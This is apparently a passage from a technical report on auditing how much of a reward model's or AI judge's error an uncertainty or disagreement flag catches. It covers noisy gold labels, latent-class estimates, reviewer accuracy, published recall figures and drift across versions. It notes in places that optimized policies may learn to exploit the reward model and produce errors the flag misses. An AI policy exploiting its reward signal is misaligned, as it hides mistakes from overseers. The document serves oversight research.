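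Human preference labels can be much noisier. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of the test data in HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences between AI responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the human label wrong for 18.4% of randomly chosen pairs and for 31.5% of pairs that an automated method had marked as suspicious. Two other AI models repeated the check, and the three differed mainly in their threshold for calling a label wrong. The exact rates therefore depend on which model checks the labels, and all three may make the same mistakes.

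Experts also disagree with each other and with other raters. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analyzes MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts and two crowdworkers compared each pair of responses. The two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of the 10,461 pairs. Each group agreed internally on 2,885 pairs, but the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of those. That exceeds the 5.7% overall error rate in the worked population, so choosing different raters could change the set of "errors" more than fixing every reward error would.

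Jha also found that three open-weight AI judges agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. If a reward model does the same, checking it against crowd labels would miss some of its errors. But the judges were too inconsistent to serve as a good gold standard. Reversing the order of the two responses reversed their preference on 24% to 45% of pairs. The reason they agreed more with the crowdworkers is unknown.

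Stable model rankings don't show that individual labels are reliable. Jha's expert and crowd labels ranked the six models in the dataset identically because many disagreements canceled out in the averages. Those disagreements can still affect flag recall, which depends on which individual judgments count as errors.

### Noise in a quality anchor

For numerical scores, the counterpart of a gold label is a quality anchor, an outside measure of how good a response is. Afrin and Shihab's identification limit implies that the error all judges share can't be measured without such an anchor. They also prove that random noise in the anchor can't be distinguished from shared error.

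The reason is that an auditor measures each judge's error by subtracting the anchor's value from the judge's score. If the anchor is 1 point too low for some response, every judge seems to overrate that response by an extra point. Differences between the judges stay the same. Suppose three judges each have a shared error variance of 0.5 and a judge-specific variance of 0.5, and the anchor's noise also has a variance of 0.5:

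| | True value | Measured with one noisy anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Shared variance | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Correlation between two judges' errors | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Variance of the average's error | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.33 | 0.33 |

An audit with this anchor would overstate how much error a disagreement flag misses, much as random false alarms lower measured recall.

Afrin and Shihab propose measuring each judge's errors against two anchors, then calculating the covariance between the errors from the first anchor and those from the second. With one anchor, this calculation multiplies the anchor's noise by itself, which always adds a positive amount. With two, it multiplies one anchor's noise by the other's. If the anchors err independently, these products average zero, and the result is the true covariance of the judges' errors.

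The remedy requires each anchor's errors to average zero and to be independent of the other anchor's errors and of the judges' errors. If the anchors share mistakes only with each other, the remedy still overstates the judges' shared error. If both anchors also make the judges' shared mistakes, subtracting either anchor cancels those mistakes, and the measured shared error can fall to zero. Afrin and Shihab therefore consider the remedy most credible when the anchors work differently, for example when one is an exact answer checker and the other is a separate AI judge.

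In a simulation with independent noise, the two-anchor estimate stayed within 0.002 of the true variance of 0.625 at every noise level. Real anchors worked less well. Two reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on grade-school math but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Even with exact answer matching as one anchor, 80 pairs of math responses gave an upper limit on the error variance too loose to be useful. Afrin and Shihab estimate that a precise limit would take about 100,000 pairs. The method gives only a variance, so an operator still needs labels on individual items to calculate recall.

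### Latent-class models

A latent-class model jointly estimates the true error rate and the accuracy of several imperfect raters, without treating any rater as correct. The basic version assumes that raters make mistakes independently of each other among items with the same true status. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) formulates this version for AI judges.

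In the simplest case, two raters never raise false alarms. Suppose 1,200 unflagged items contain 36 errors, and each rater finds 24 of them. If the raters err independently, they should have 16 of these errors in common, and the estimated total is 24 × 24 / 16 = 36. If both raters instead miss the same 12 errors, they have all 24 in common, and the estimate falls to 24 × 24 / 24 = 24. If review caught 40 errors among the flagged items, estimated recall is then 40/64 = 62.5%, while true recall is 40/76 = 52.6%.

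AI judges violate the independence assumption because they make many of the same errors. In the nine-model panel, Kohli found that the models also tended to err toward the same label. "Contradiction" made up 51% of the wrong answers on items that every model got wrong, although it was the correct label for only 16.5% of all items.

Analysts who wrongly assume that tests are independent can overestimate the tests' sensitivity. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) simulated four medical tests, two of which gave correlated results among diseased patients. Across 504 combinations of settings, a model that assumed independence overestimated the sensitivity of the correlated tests by a median of 9.4 percentage points. Its 95% intervals for those sensitivities contained the true value only about 18%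 of the time. With 5,000 patients, the largest sample, coverage fell to about 5% because the intervals became narrower around biased estimates.

Standard checks of the model's fit did not reliably reveal the problem. One common check flagged the correlated pair in 12.1% of datasets and an independent pair in 64.9%. The model accounted for the correlated tests' high agreement by overestimating their accuracy, so it fit the other two tests poorly. In some settings where the independent tests were much more accurate than the correlated ones, the estimates were nearly unbiased and the check flagged the correlated pair.

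A flawed latent-class model can still be better than treating a flawed label as perfect. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated four similar blood tests and an independent culture test. When they treated the culture as perfect, the 95% intervals for the blood tests' specificity never contained the true value. Intervals from a latent-class model that assumed independence contained it about 95% of the time, even when the blood tests were dependent. But when that dependence was among infected patients, the same model's intervals for the culture's specificity contained the true value only 8% of the time. Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for dependence even when it is uncertain, because doing so among infected patients reduced precision very little.

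Without any assumption about dependence or accuracy, a panel's answers reveal nothing about the true error rate. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove this by pointing out that the answers could be unrelated to the truth, in which case they fit any rate from 0% to 100%. Assuming that errors get at least as many "wrong" votes as correct judgments doesn't help, because this still allows equal numbers of votes. The panel becomes informative once outside evidence sets a minimum for its sensitivity and specificity:

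lowest true rate = (measured rate + minimum specificity − 1) / minimum specificity

highest true rate = measured rate / minimum sensitivity

Results below 0% or above 100% are cut off at those limits. The raters found error rates of 31.4% among flagged items and 4.94% among unflagged ones. If their sensitivity is at least 80% and their specificity at least 98% in both groups, there are 3,000 to 3,925 flagged errors and 2,700 to about 5,560 missed ones, so recall is between 35% and 59%. This range ignores sampling error, but it holds even if the raters make some of the same mistakes as the reward system and recognize flagged errors more often than missed ones.

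### Designing the labeling

Good labeling can prevent some mistakes that are hard to correct afterward. The basic precautions are to hide each item's flag status from the raters and to use the same labeling procedure for flagged and unflagged items. QUADAS-2, the checklist Storey and colleagues used to assess typhoid studies, includes the medical equivalents of both. Hiding the reward's scores and which response it scored higher also keeps this information from influencing the raters.

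Raters should put equal effort into flagged and unflagged items because confident errors often look correct at first. If they spend more time on flagged items and find 95% of the errors there but only 75% of the errors in unflagged items, measured recall rises to 58.5%. Raters should have the same time, instructions and tools, such as web search or the ability to run code, for both groups.

Adjudication, in which a more senior rater settles doubtful labels, should also cover both flagged and unflagged items. Suppose the first raters wrongly mark 2% of correct judgments as errors. Measured recall is 40.3% if adjudicators fix these mistakes only in the flagged items, 53.8% if they fix them only in the unflagged items, and the true 52.6% if they fix them in both.

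*OSReward* (2026), a benchmark of reward models for agents that operate computers, used a thorough labeling process. Three annotators independently labeled each recorded task attempt and wrote down their reasons, and experienced researchers settled the disagreements. This took about 800 hours, including re-checking a set of hard cases. But adjudicating only disagreements, as in discrepant analysis, leaves shared mistakes uncorrected, so adjudicators should also check a random sample of items on which the raters agree. Li and colleagues added 20 control items to the 163 disputed ones they checked, but so few controls could reveal only very common shared mistakes.

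The operator can measure the raters' accuracy directly by planting items whose correct answers are already known. To estimate the raters' sensitivity on errors that the flag misses, the operator must plant errors of that kind. If raters recognize 45 of 50 such errors, their estimated sensitivity is 90%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 78% to 97%. The operator should mix planted items into the ordinary queue and leave them out of the recall calculation.

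Planting errors that someone has already noticed can overstate sensitivity, because they are probably easier to recognize than errors nobody has found. An operator can avoid part of this problem by altering a fact in a correct answer, as Selvam and Ghosh did with source passages, or by using math problems with known answers. But artificial errors may still differ from the ones a reward model makes with high confidence.

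When experts disagree about which response is better, more careful adjudication may not produce a single correct label. Jha recommends that reports state which group of raters supplied the labels. An operator with labels from two groups can calculate recall separately for each. Dropping disputed items would change the population being measured, and could remove more flagged errors than missed ones if ambiguous items are more likely to be flagged.

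### Measuring how often reviewers correct flagged errors

The catch rate depends on ordinary reviewers as well as on the flag. Omurtag and Fenton (2012), in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, make the same distinction in medicine, where what matters to a patient is often the combined accuracy of a test and the person who interprets it. In their study, specialists read recordings of emergency patients' brain activity with full patient information, and others later read the same recordings without it. Assuming the first reading was perfect, the second had a specificity of 64% after correction for differences between readers. Assuming the first reading had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, the corrected specificity of the second was 81%. An operator who is unsure how accurate the gold labels are can likewise report the catch rate under several assumptions about their accuracy.

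To measure reviewer sensitivity, experts label a random sample of flagged items without seeing what the reviewers decided. If a sample of 200 contains 60 errors and the reviewers corrected 48 of them, their sensitivity is 80%, with an exact 95% interval from 68% to 89%. The catch rate is then 42.1%, as before, and uncertainty about the reviewers' sensitivity alone gives it a range of 36% to 47%. The sample must include items the reviewers left unchanged, because otherwise their sensitivity always appears to be 100%.

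The same sample shows how often reviewers turn correct judgments into errors. If they do this to 2% of the 7,000 correct flagged judgments in the worked population, they add 140 errors, and the total remaining after review rises from 3,300 to 3,440. Reviewers should not know which items the experts will check, because they may review those more carefully than the rest of the queue.

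## Recall figures from published studies and when they stop applying

Several recent studies report enough detail to calculate the recall of an uncertainty flag. Most test answer checkers or AI judges, and two test reward models. Every test item in these studies has a gold label, whether or not the flag selected it, so there is no verification bias to correct with weights. Each figure still applies only to the model, data and review budget in the test.

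### Recall when reviewers check 5% of answers

Gulati and Wunder had three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters solve math problems from GSM8K and the harder MATH set, then had each model judge its own answers. An answer was an error if it did not match the benchmark's answer key. The gold set was the full test set, except for answers cut off by the length limit.

One study compared two ways of flagging answers for review, each of which selected the 5% with the lowest scores. The first used the judge's probability of "yes" as the score. The second used a probe, a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is correct from the judge's internal activations while it judges that answer. Each probe was trained on about 7,000 answers labeled for correctness, while the judge's probability required no such labels.

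| Model and dataset | Error rate | Recall, judge's score | Recall, probe | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6.1% | 26.3% | 48.7% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8.1% | 30.8% | 40.2% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.8% | 12.0% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18.4% | 20.0% | 25.4% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27.0% | 15.7% | 17.0% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49.4% | 8.0% | 10.1% | 10% |

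The ceiling is the recall a perfect flag would have with the same number of reviews. It equals the review share divided by the error rate, capped at 100%. Llama got almost half of the MATH problems wrong, so reviewing 5% of its answers could catch at most about a tenth of its errors. The probe reached this ceiling, so practically every answer it flagged was wrong. A better signal could not have raised recall at this budget, and 47% of the unreviewed answers were still wrong.

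When the ceiling is below 100%, dividing recall by the ceiling gives precision. Gemma's probe had the highest recall in the table, 48.7%, but only 59% of the answers it flagged on GSM8K were wrong. Comparing recall across populations with different error rates can therefore make the less precise flag look better. Gemma also made only 80 errors on GSM8K, of which the probe caught 39, so the 95% interval for its recall runs from about 38% to 60%.

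### Why AUROC does not give recall at one budget

AUROC, as noted earlier, is a rescaled average of recall over all review budgets. Gulati and Wunder prove the exact relation:

average recall = error rate / 2 + (1 − error rate) × AUROC

The proof increases the review budget gradually from zero to 100%. At every point, the reviewed items are a mixture of errors and correct judgments:

share reviewed = error rate × recall + (1 − error rate) × share of correct judgments flagged

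Each small increase in the budget therefore consists of additional errors and additional correct judgments. The average recall over all budgets is the sum of recall multiplied by each small increase. For the errors, recall is multiplied by its own increases as it rises from 0 to 1, which gives 1/2. For the correct judgments, the sum is the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the share of correct judgments flagged.

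Average recall across review budgets gives an 80% budget as much weight as a 5% budget. On GSM8K, Qwen's judge score had an AUROC of 0.873 and its probe had one of 0.858, which correspond to average recalls of 84% and 83%. But at 5% review, the probe caught 40.2% of the errors and the judge score caught 30.8%. The probe's advantage had disappeared by 20% review.

Two populations can also have the same AUROC but different recall because their error rates differ. Llama's judge score had an AUROC of 0.70 on both datasets, but its recall at 5% review was 12.0% on GSM8K and 8.0% on MATH, where the ceiling on recall was much lower.

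### Interval width in reward models

*RewardUQ* tests reward models directly, using the preference labels of RewardBench as gold labels. It compares four ways to estimate uncertainty:

- an ensemble of 20 small scoring heads on one shared model
- an ensemble of eight adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify the shared model
- dropout, which scores a response 20 times with random parts of the model switched off
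- a Bayesian linear head, which estimates how uncertain the weights of the final scoring layer are

The paper plots each method's accuracy and its rate of confident errors, but not recall. Recall follows from those two rates:

flag recall = unconfident errors / all errors = 1 − confident error rate / overall error rate

An uncertainty flag can have lower recall on a more accurate reward model. Suppose a larger model reduces the overall error rate from 20% to 10% but the confident error rate only from 4% to 3%. The flag misses the confident errors, so its recall falls from 80% to 70%. *RewardUQ* reports a tendency in this direction. Larger models were more overconfident, and their confident error rate improved less than their rate of confident correct judgments.

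Wider intervals overlap more often, so the flag selects more pairs. An appendix contains two sets of invented counts that show what this does to recall:

| Intervals | Right, unflagged | Right, flagged | Wrong, unflagged | Wrong, flagged | Share reviewed | Flag recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower | 70 | 30 | 5 | 5 | 32% | 50% |
| Wider | 40 | 60 | 2 | 8 | 62% | 80% |

The wider intervals add 33 reviews and catch 3 more errors, or one error per 11 reviews. Reviewing pairs at random would find errors at the same rate, because 10 of the 110 judgments are wrong. Recall rose by 30 percentage points only because reviewers checked more pairs, so a recall figure is hard to interpret without the share of items reviewed.

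*RewardUQ* ranks methods by a score that rewards confident correct judgments and penalizes confident errors:

score = confident right / (right + 0.2 × wrong) − confident wrong / (wrong + 0.2 × right)

The narrower intervals score 0.52 and the wider ones 0.33, so this ranking favors the flag with lower recall. The experiments also used different interval widths, with β = 2 for the scoring heads and dropout but β = 0.5 for the Bayesian head. Comparing the methods' recall would first require adjusting β until each method flagged the same share of pairs.

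### Confident errors in AI judges

Li and colleagues report how many of each AI judge's errors had a confidence of at least 0.9. Flagging only verdicts with confidence below 0.9 would miss exactly those errors. In the table, each pair has one verdict, and an error is a verdict that contradicts the benchmark's label. The shares of GPT-6's verdicts that would be flagged are estimates based on its reported error rates.

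| Judge and benchmark | Errors with confidence of 0.9 or more | Flag recall | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV, RewardBench | 21% | 79% | 23% |
| GPT-6, RewardBench | 41% | 59% | about 12% |
| JEV, JudgeBench | 12% | 88% | 61% |
| GPT-6, JudgeBench | 25% | 75% | about 14% |

JEV's flag has higher recall on both benchmarks, mainly because JEV's confidence is less often high, so more of its verdicts are flagged. On JudgeBench, GPT-6's flag catches about five times as many errors as a random flag of the same size, and JEV's catches 1.4 times as many. A threshold of 0.9 flags very different shares of the two judges' verdicts, so the share of errors made with high confidence does not show which judge's confidence score better separates errors from correct verdicts.

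On HaluEval, the same threshold flags 17% of JEV's verdicts and catches about 55% of its apparent errors, but the 55% figure is unreliable because of the wrong benchmark labels described earlier.

In a further test, Li and colleagues fixed the 0.9 threshold before they looked at the results and averaged JEV's confidence over both orders of each pair. On 1,340 new RewardBench pairs, the flag caught 82% of JEV's errors and sent 25% of the pairs to GPT-6. On 270 new JudgeBench pairs, it caught 90% of the errors and sent 65% of the pairs.

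Disagreement between two judges is a different kind of flag. Huang, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges*, used it to decide which AI-generated labels were reliable enough for training. Two judges, Muse Glimmer 30B and Gemma 4 31B, matched each payment record to one of about 20 candidate merchants or answered that none matched. Experts had labeled all 2,000 test records. The task is not reward modeling, but a training label plays a similar role to a reward, and the flag has the same structure.

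At the standard confidence threshold of 0.70, the judges disagreed on about 206 records. They agreed on the other 1,794 but were both wrong on 58 of those. Muse made 113 errors in total, so disagreement caught 55 of them, a recall of 49%. These results happen to resemble the worked population closely:

| | Merchant matching | Worked population |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Share reviewed | 10.3% | 10% |
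| Precision | 27% | 30% |
| Residual error rate | 3.2% | 3% |
| Flag recall | 49% | 52.6% |

Huang and colleagues then accepted a match only at a confidence of 0.86 or more, and counted a judge's match as "no match" if its confidence was below 0.80. This raised the number of records for review to 367 but caught only 7 more of Muse's 113 errors. For 46 of the 51 wrong labels that remained, both judges had answered "no match" although the experts had found a match.

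None of those 46 errors was in the review queue. The judges still agreed on "no match" when the researchers removed the confidence requirement, so no choice of thresholds could raise recall above 67 of 113, or 59%, however many matches reviewers checked. Unlike the budget ceiling, this limit comes from errors the judges share.

Two other judges, GPT OSS 120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, together found a correct match for 22 of these 46 cases, but all four models failed on the other 24. Huang and colleagues conclude that an audit has to sample accepted labels, particularly the "no match" ones. The "no match" labels also form a natural stratum for sampling, since 6.6% of those accepted were wrong, compared with 0.5% of the accepted matches.

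Disagreement can be even less useful for the most confident errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, three AI judges repeated most of Decider Choice's confident errors and an even larger share of JEV's. They repeated the error in 242 of their 252 verdicts on 84 confident JEV errors, so flagging every case where any of the three dissented would have caught at most 10 of the 84.

### Why an accuracy gain is not recall

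Xu and colleagues measured how much accuracy improved when their reward model sent uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a stronger AI judge. On RewardBench, accuracy was 87.3% with the reward model alone and 92.3% when every pair went to the judge. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can judge correctly despite differences in style, the figures were 68.0% and 88.1%. They also tested sending roughly 2% to 44% of pairs, and choosing those pairs by uncertainty gave higher accuracy than choosing the same number at random.

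This comparison shows that the flag beat chance, but it does not give recall. The accuracy gain also depends on what the stronger judge does with the pairs it receives:

accuracy gain = (flagged errors the judge corrects − correct verdicts it changes to wrong ones) / all judgments

Recall can be much higher than the net reduction in errors. When every pair is sent to the judge, recall is 100% by definition, because the judge sees every error. Yet accuracy on RewardBench rose by only 5.0 of a possible 12.7 percentage points, a net reduction in errors of 39%. On RM-Bench the reduction was 63%. Reading these percentages as recall would greatly underestimate how many errors the flag catches.

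The accuracy gain sets a lower limit on recall, because the judge cannot correct an error it never receives. If some threshold had improved accuracy on RewardBench by 3 points, recall at that threshold would have been at least 3 / 12.7, or 24%.

High accuracy after escalation does not prove complete recall either. In a live test on 570 pairs from two new sources, Li and colleagues found that JEV with escalation to GPT-6 matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%. The flag sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 and caught 93% of JEV's errors. The missed 7% did not lower accuracy below GPT-6's because GPT-6 makes some of the same errors and JEV was right on some pairs that GPT-6 would have gotten wrong.

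### How a flag degrades when data and protocol change

Gulati and Wunder also trained each probe on one math dataset and tested it on the other. The table gives the AUROC on each test set.

| Model and test set | Probe trained on the same dataset | Probe trained on the other dataset | Judge's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 0.879 | 0.808 | 0.848 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 0.914 | 0.808 | 0.822 |
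| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.858 | 0.819 | 0.873 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 0.888 | 0.763 | 0.848 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.813 | 0.757 | 0.697 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.865 | 0.595 | 0.696 |

Every probe got worse. For Llama on MATH, the fall from 0.865 to 0.595 reduces average recall over all budgets from 68% to 55%, compared with 50% for random flagging. This probe had reached its ceiling at 5% review, so an excellent result in one setting does not guarantee one in another. The tests do not isolate a cause, because the precision of the model's weights and the length limit on answers changed along with the dataset.

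Gulati and Wunder tried to make the probe depend less on superficial features by building a version that removed whatever they could predict from seven surface features of an answer, such as its length and number of digits. When they moved Llama's version from GSM8K to MATH, its AUROC fell to 0.448, so it ranked errors slightly worse than chance. The relation between the surface features and the activations had probably changed, in which case the correction itself added error. A detector that used only the seven features lost at most 0.030 AUROC in any transfer, although the judge's own score outperformed it in four of the six tests.

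The judge's score required no training and beat the transferred probe in five of the six tests. Gulati and Wunder therefore recommend it as the fallback when there are no labeled data from the new setting. They also advise operators to revalidate a probe after any change to the model, data or generation settings.

A flag that needs no training can degrade as well. The same version of JEV produced these results on different data:

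| Data | AUROC of JEV's confidence |
|---|---|
| RewardBench pairs | 0.88 |
| RM-Bench pairs, both answers in the same style | 0.84 |
| RM-Bench pairs, wrong answer more elaborate | 0.76 |
| Pairs testing explicit formatting instructions | 0.57 |
| Long answers judged without a reference | 0.50 |

Li and colleagues report all five figures. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports 0.57 to 0.70 for six sets of rubric ratings and 0.49 for essays by English learners, where flagging by JEV's confidence was no better than flagging at random.

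When the data shift but the operator keeps the threshold fixed, the review workload can change more than recall. At a threshold of 0.9, JEV's flag selected 25% of the new RewardBench pairs and 52% of the RM-Bench pairs with a more elaborate wrong answer. Recall was similar, at 82% and roughly 84%, but the residual error rate rose from 1.7% to 7.9%. If the operator fixes the review quota instead, recall changes.

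Li and colleagues recommend choosing a new threshold for each workload, using about 100 local labels. In their live test, this led to stricter thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99. They chose thresholds to preserve accuracy, not to reach a target recall. JEV was also wrong on about a quarter of the pairs in that test, whereas 100 random labels from the worked population would contain only about 6 errors, too few to choose a threshold reliably.

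### A standing audit of unflagged items

Recall can change with every new version, so an operator needs a continuing supply of gold labels from unflagged items. A standing audit provides them by sending each unflagged judgment to a gold labeler with a small fixed probability. At 1%, the system in the worked example would get about 900 labels per 100,000 judgments and find about 27 missed errors. If routine review of flagged items doesn't produce gold-quality labels, the audit also needs a random sample of flagged items.

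For each sampled item, the operator records the versions of the policy, the reward model and the flag, along with the threshold and the sampling probability, and then calculates recall separately for each combination of versions. In the earlier example, optimization doubled the number of missed errors and lowered recall from 52.6% to 35.7%. Pooling equal numbers of judgments from before and after the change would give 42.6%, which is wrong for both policies.

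The audit needs enough labels to detect such a change. With 900 labels per version, the expected number of missed errors in the sample rises from 27 to 54, a difference of about three standard errors. With 100 labels, it rises from 3 to 6, a difference of only one standard error, which could easily be chance.

Auditing a fixed percentage can give too few labels when a version is in use only briefly. If the system makes 10,000 judgments before the next update, a 1% audit labels about 90 unflagged items and finds fewer than 3 missed errors. Sampling 10% would restore the original number of labels. During reinforcement learning the policy changes continuously, so the operator can divide the run into periods and sample each one. A separate estimate for the last period is useful because optimization has had the most time by then to find errors that the flag misses.

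Operators can also monitor the share of items flagged and the precision of review without labeling more items. A sudden change in either is a good reason to measure recall early, but stable figures don't justify skipping the audit.

### What old labels can still contribute

Old labels are most useful if the operator stored the correct verdict, such as which response was better, and not just whether the old reward model was wrong. The next table assumes that the old labels came from a random sample and that nobody used them to build or tune the new version.

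| What changed | Use of the old labels | New labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold or flag | Apply the new rule to the old items and recalculate recall | None, if the data are unchanged |
| Reward model | Score the old responses again and compare with the stored verdicts | None for recall on the old responses |
| Policy or mix of prompts | Provide a baseline for comparison | A random sample of new judgments |
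| Labeling instructions | Show how much the new instructions alter verdicts, after relabeling some items | A new sample under the new instructions |

A new reward model often changes the data too, because it affects which responses the system selects and what the policy learns to write. Rescoring the old responses can help find the cause of a drop in recall. If recall falls on the old responses, the new reward model or flag is at least part of the cause. If recall is stable on the old responses but lower on new ones, the change in the data is the more likely cause.

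Operators can also adjust old estimates for a known change in the mix of items. In the earlier example, the error rate was 10% among 15,000 unflagged high-reward outputs and 1.6% among the other 75,000 unflagged items. If a new policy doubles the unflagged high-reward outputs to 30,000 and leaves 60,000 others, applying the old rates gives 3,000 + 960 = 3,960 missed errors. If flagged errors stay at 3,000, predicted recall is 43.1%. This forecast assumes that each group's error rate stays the same, which is doubtful if the new policy has learned to exploit the reward model. A fresh sample from both groups would test the assumption.

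Once an audit period is over, the operator can use its labels to tune the flag or train an error predictor, and use the next period's labels to measure the result. Confident errors from past audits can also serve as a regression test of whether a new flag catches known failures. The share it catches does not estimate recall, because the developers may have designed the flag around those failures and the new policy may produce different ones.
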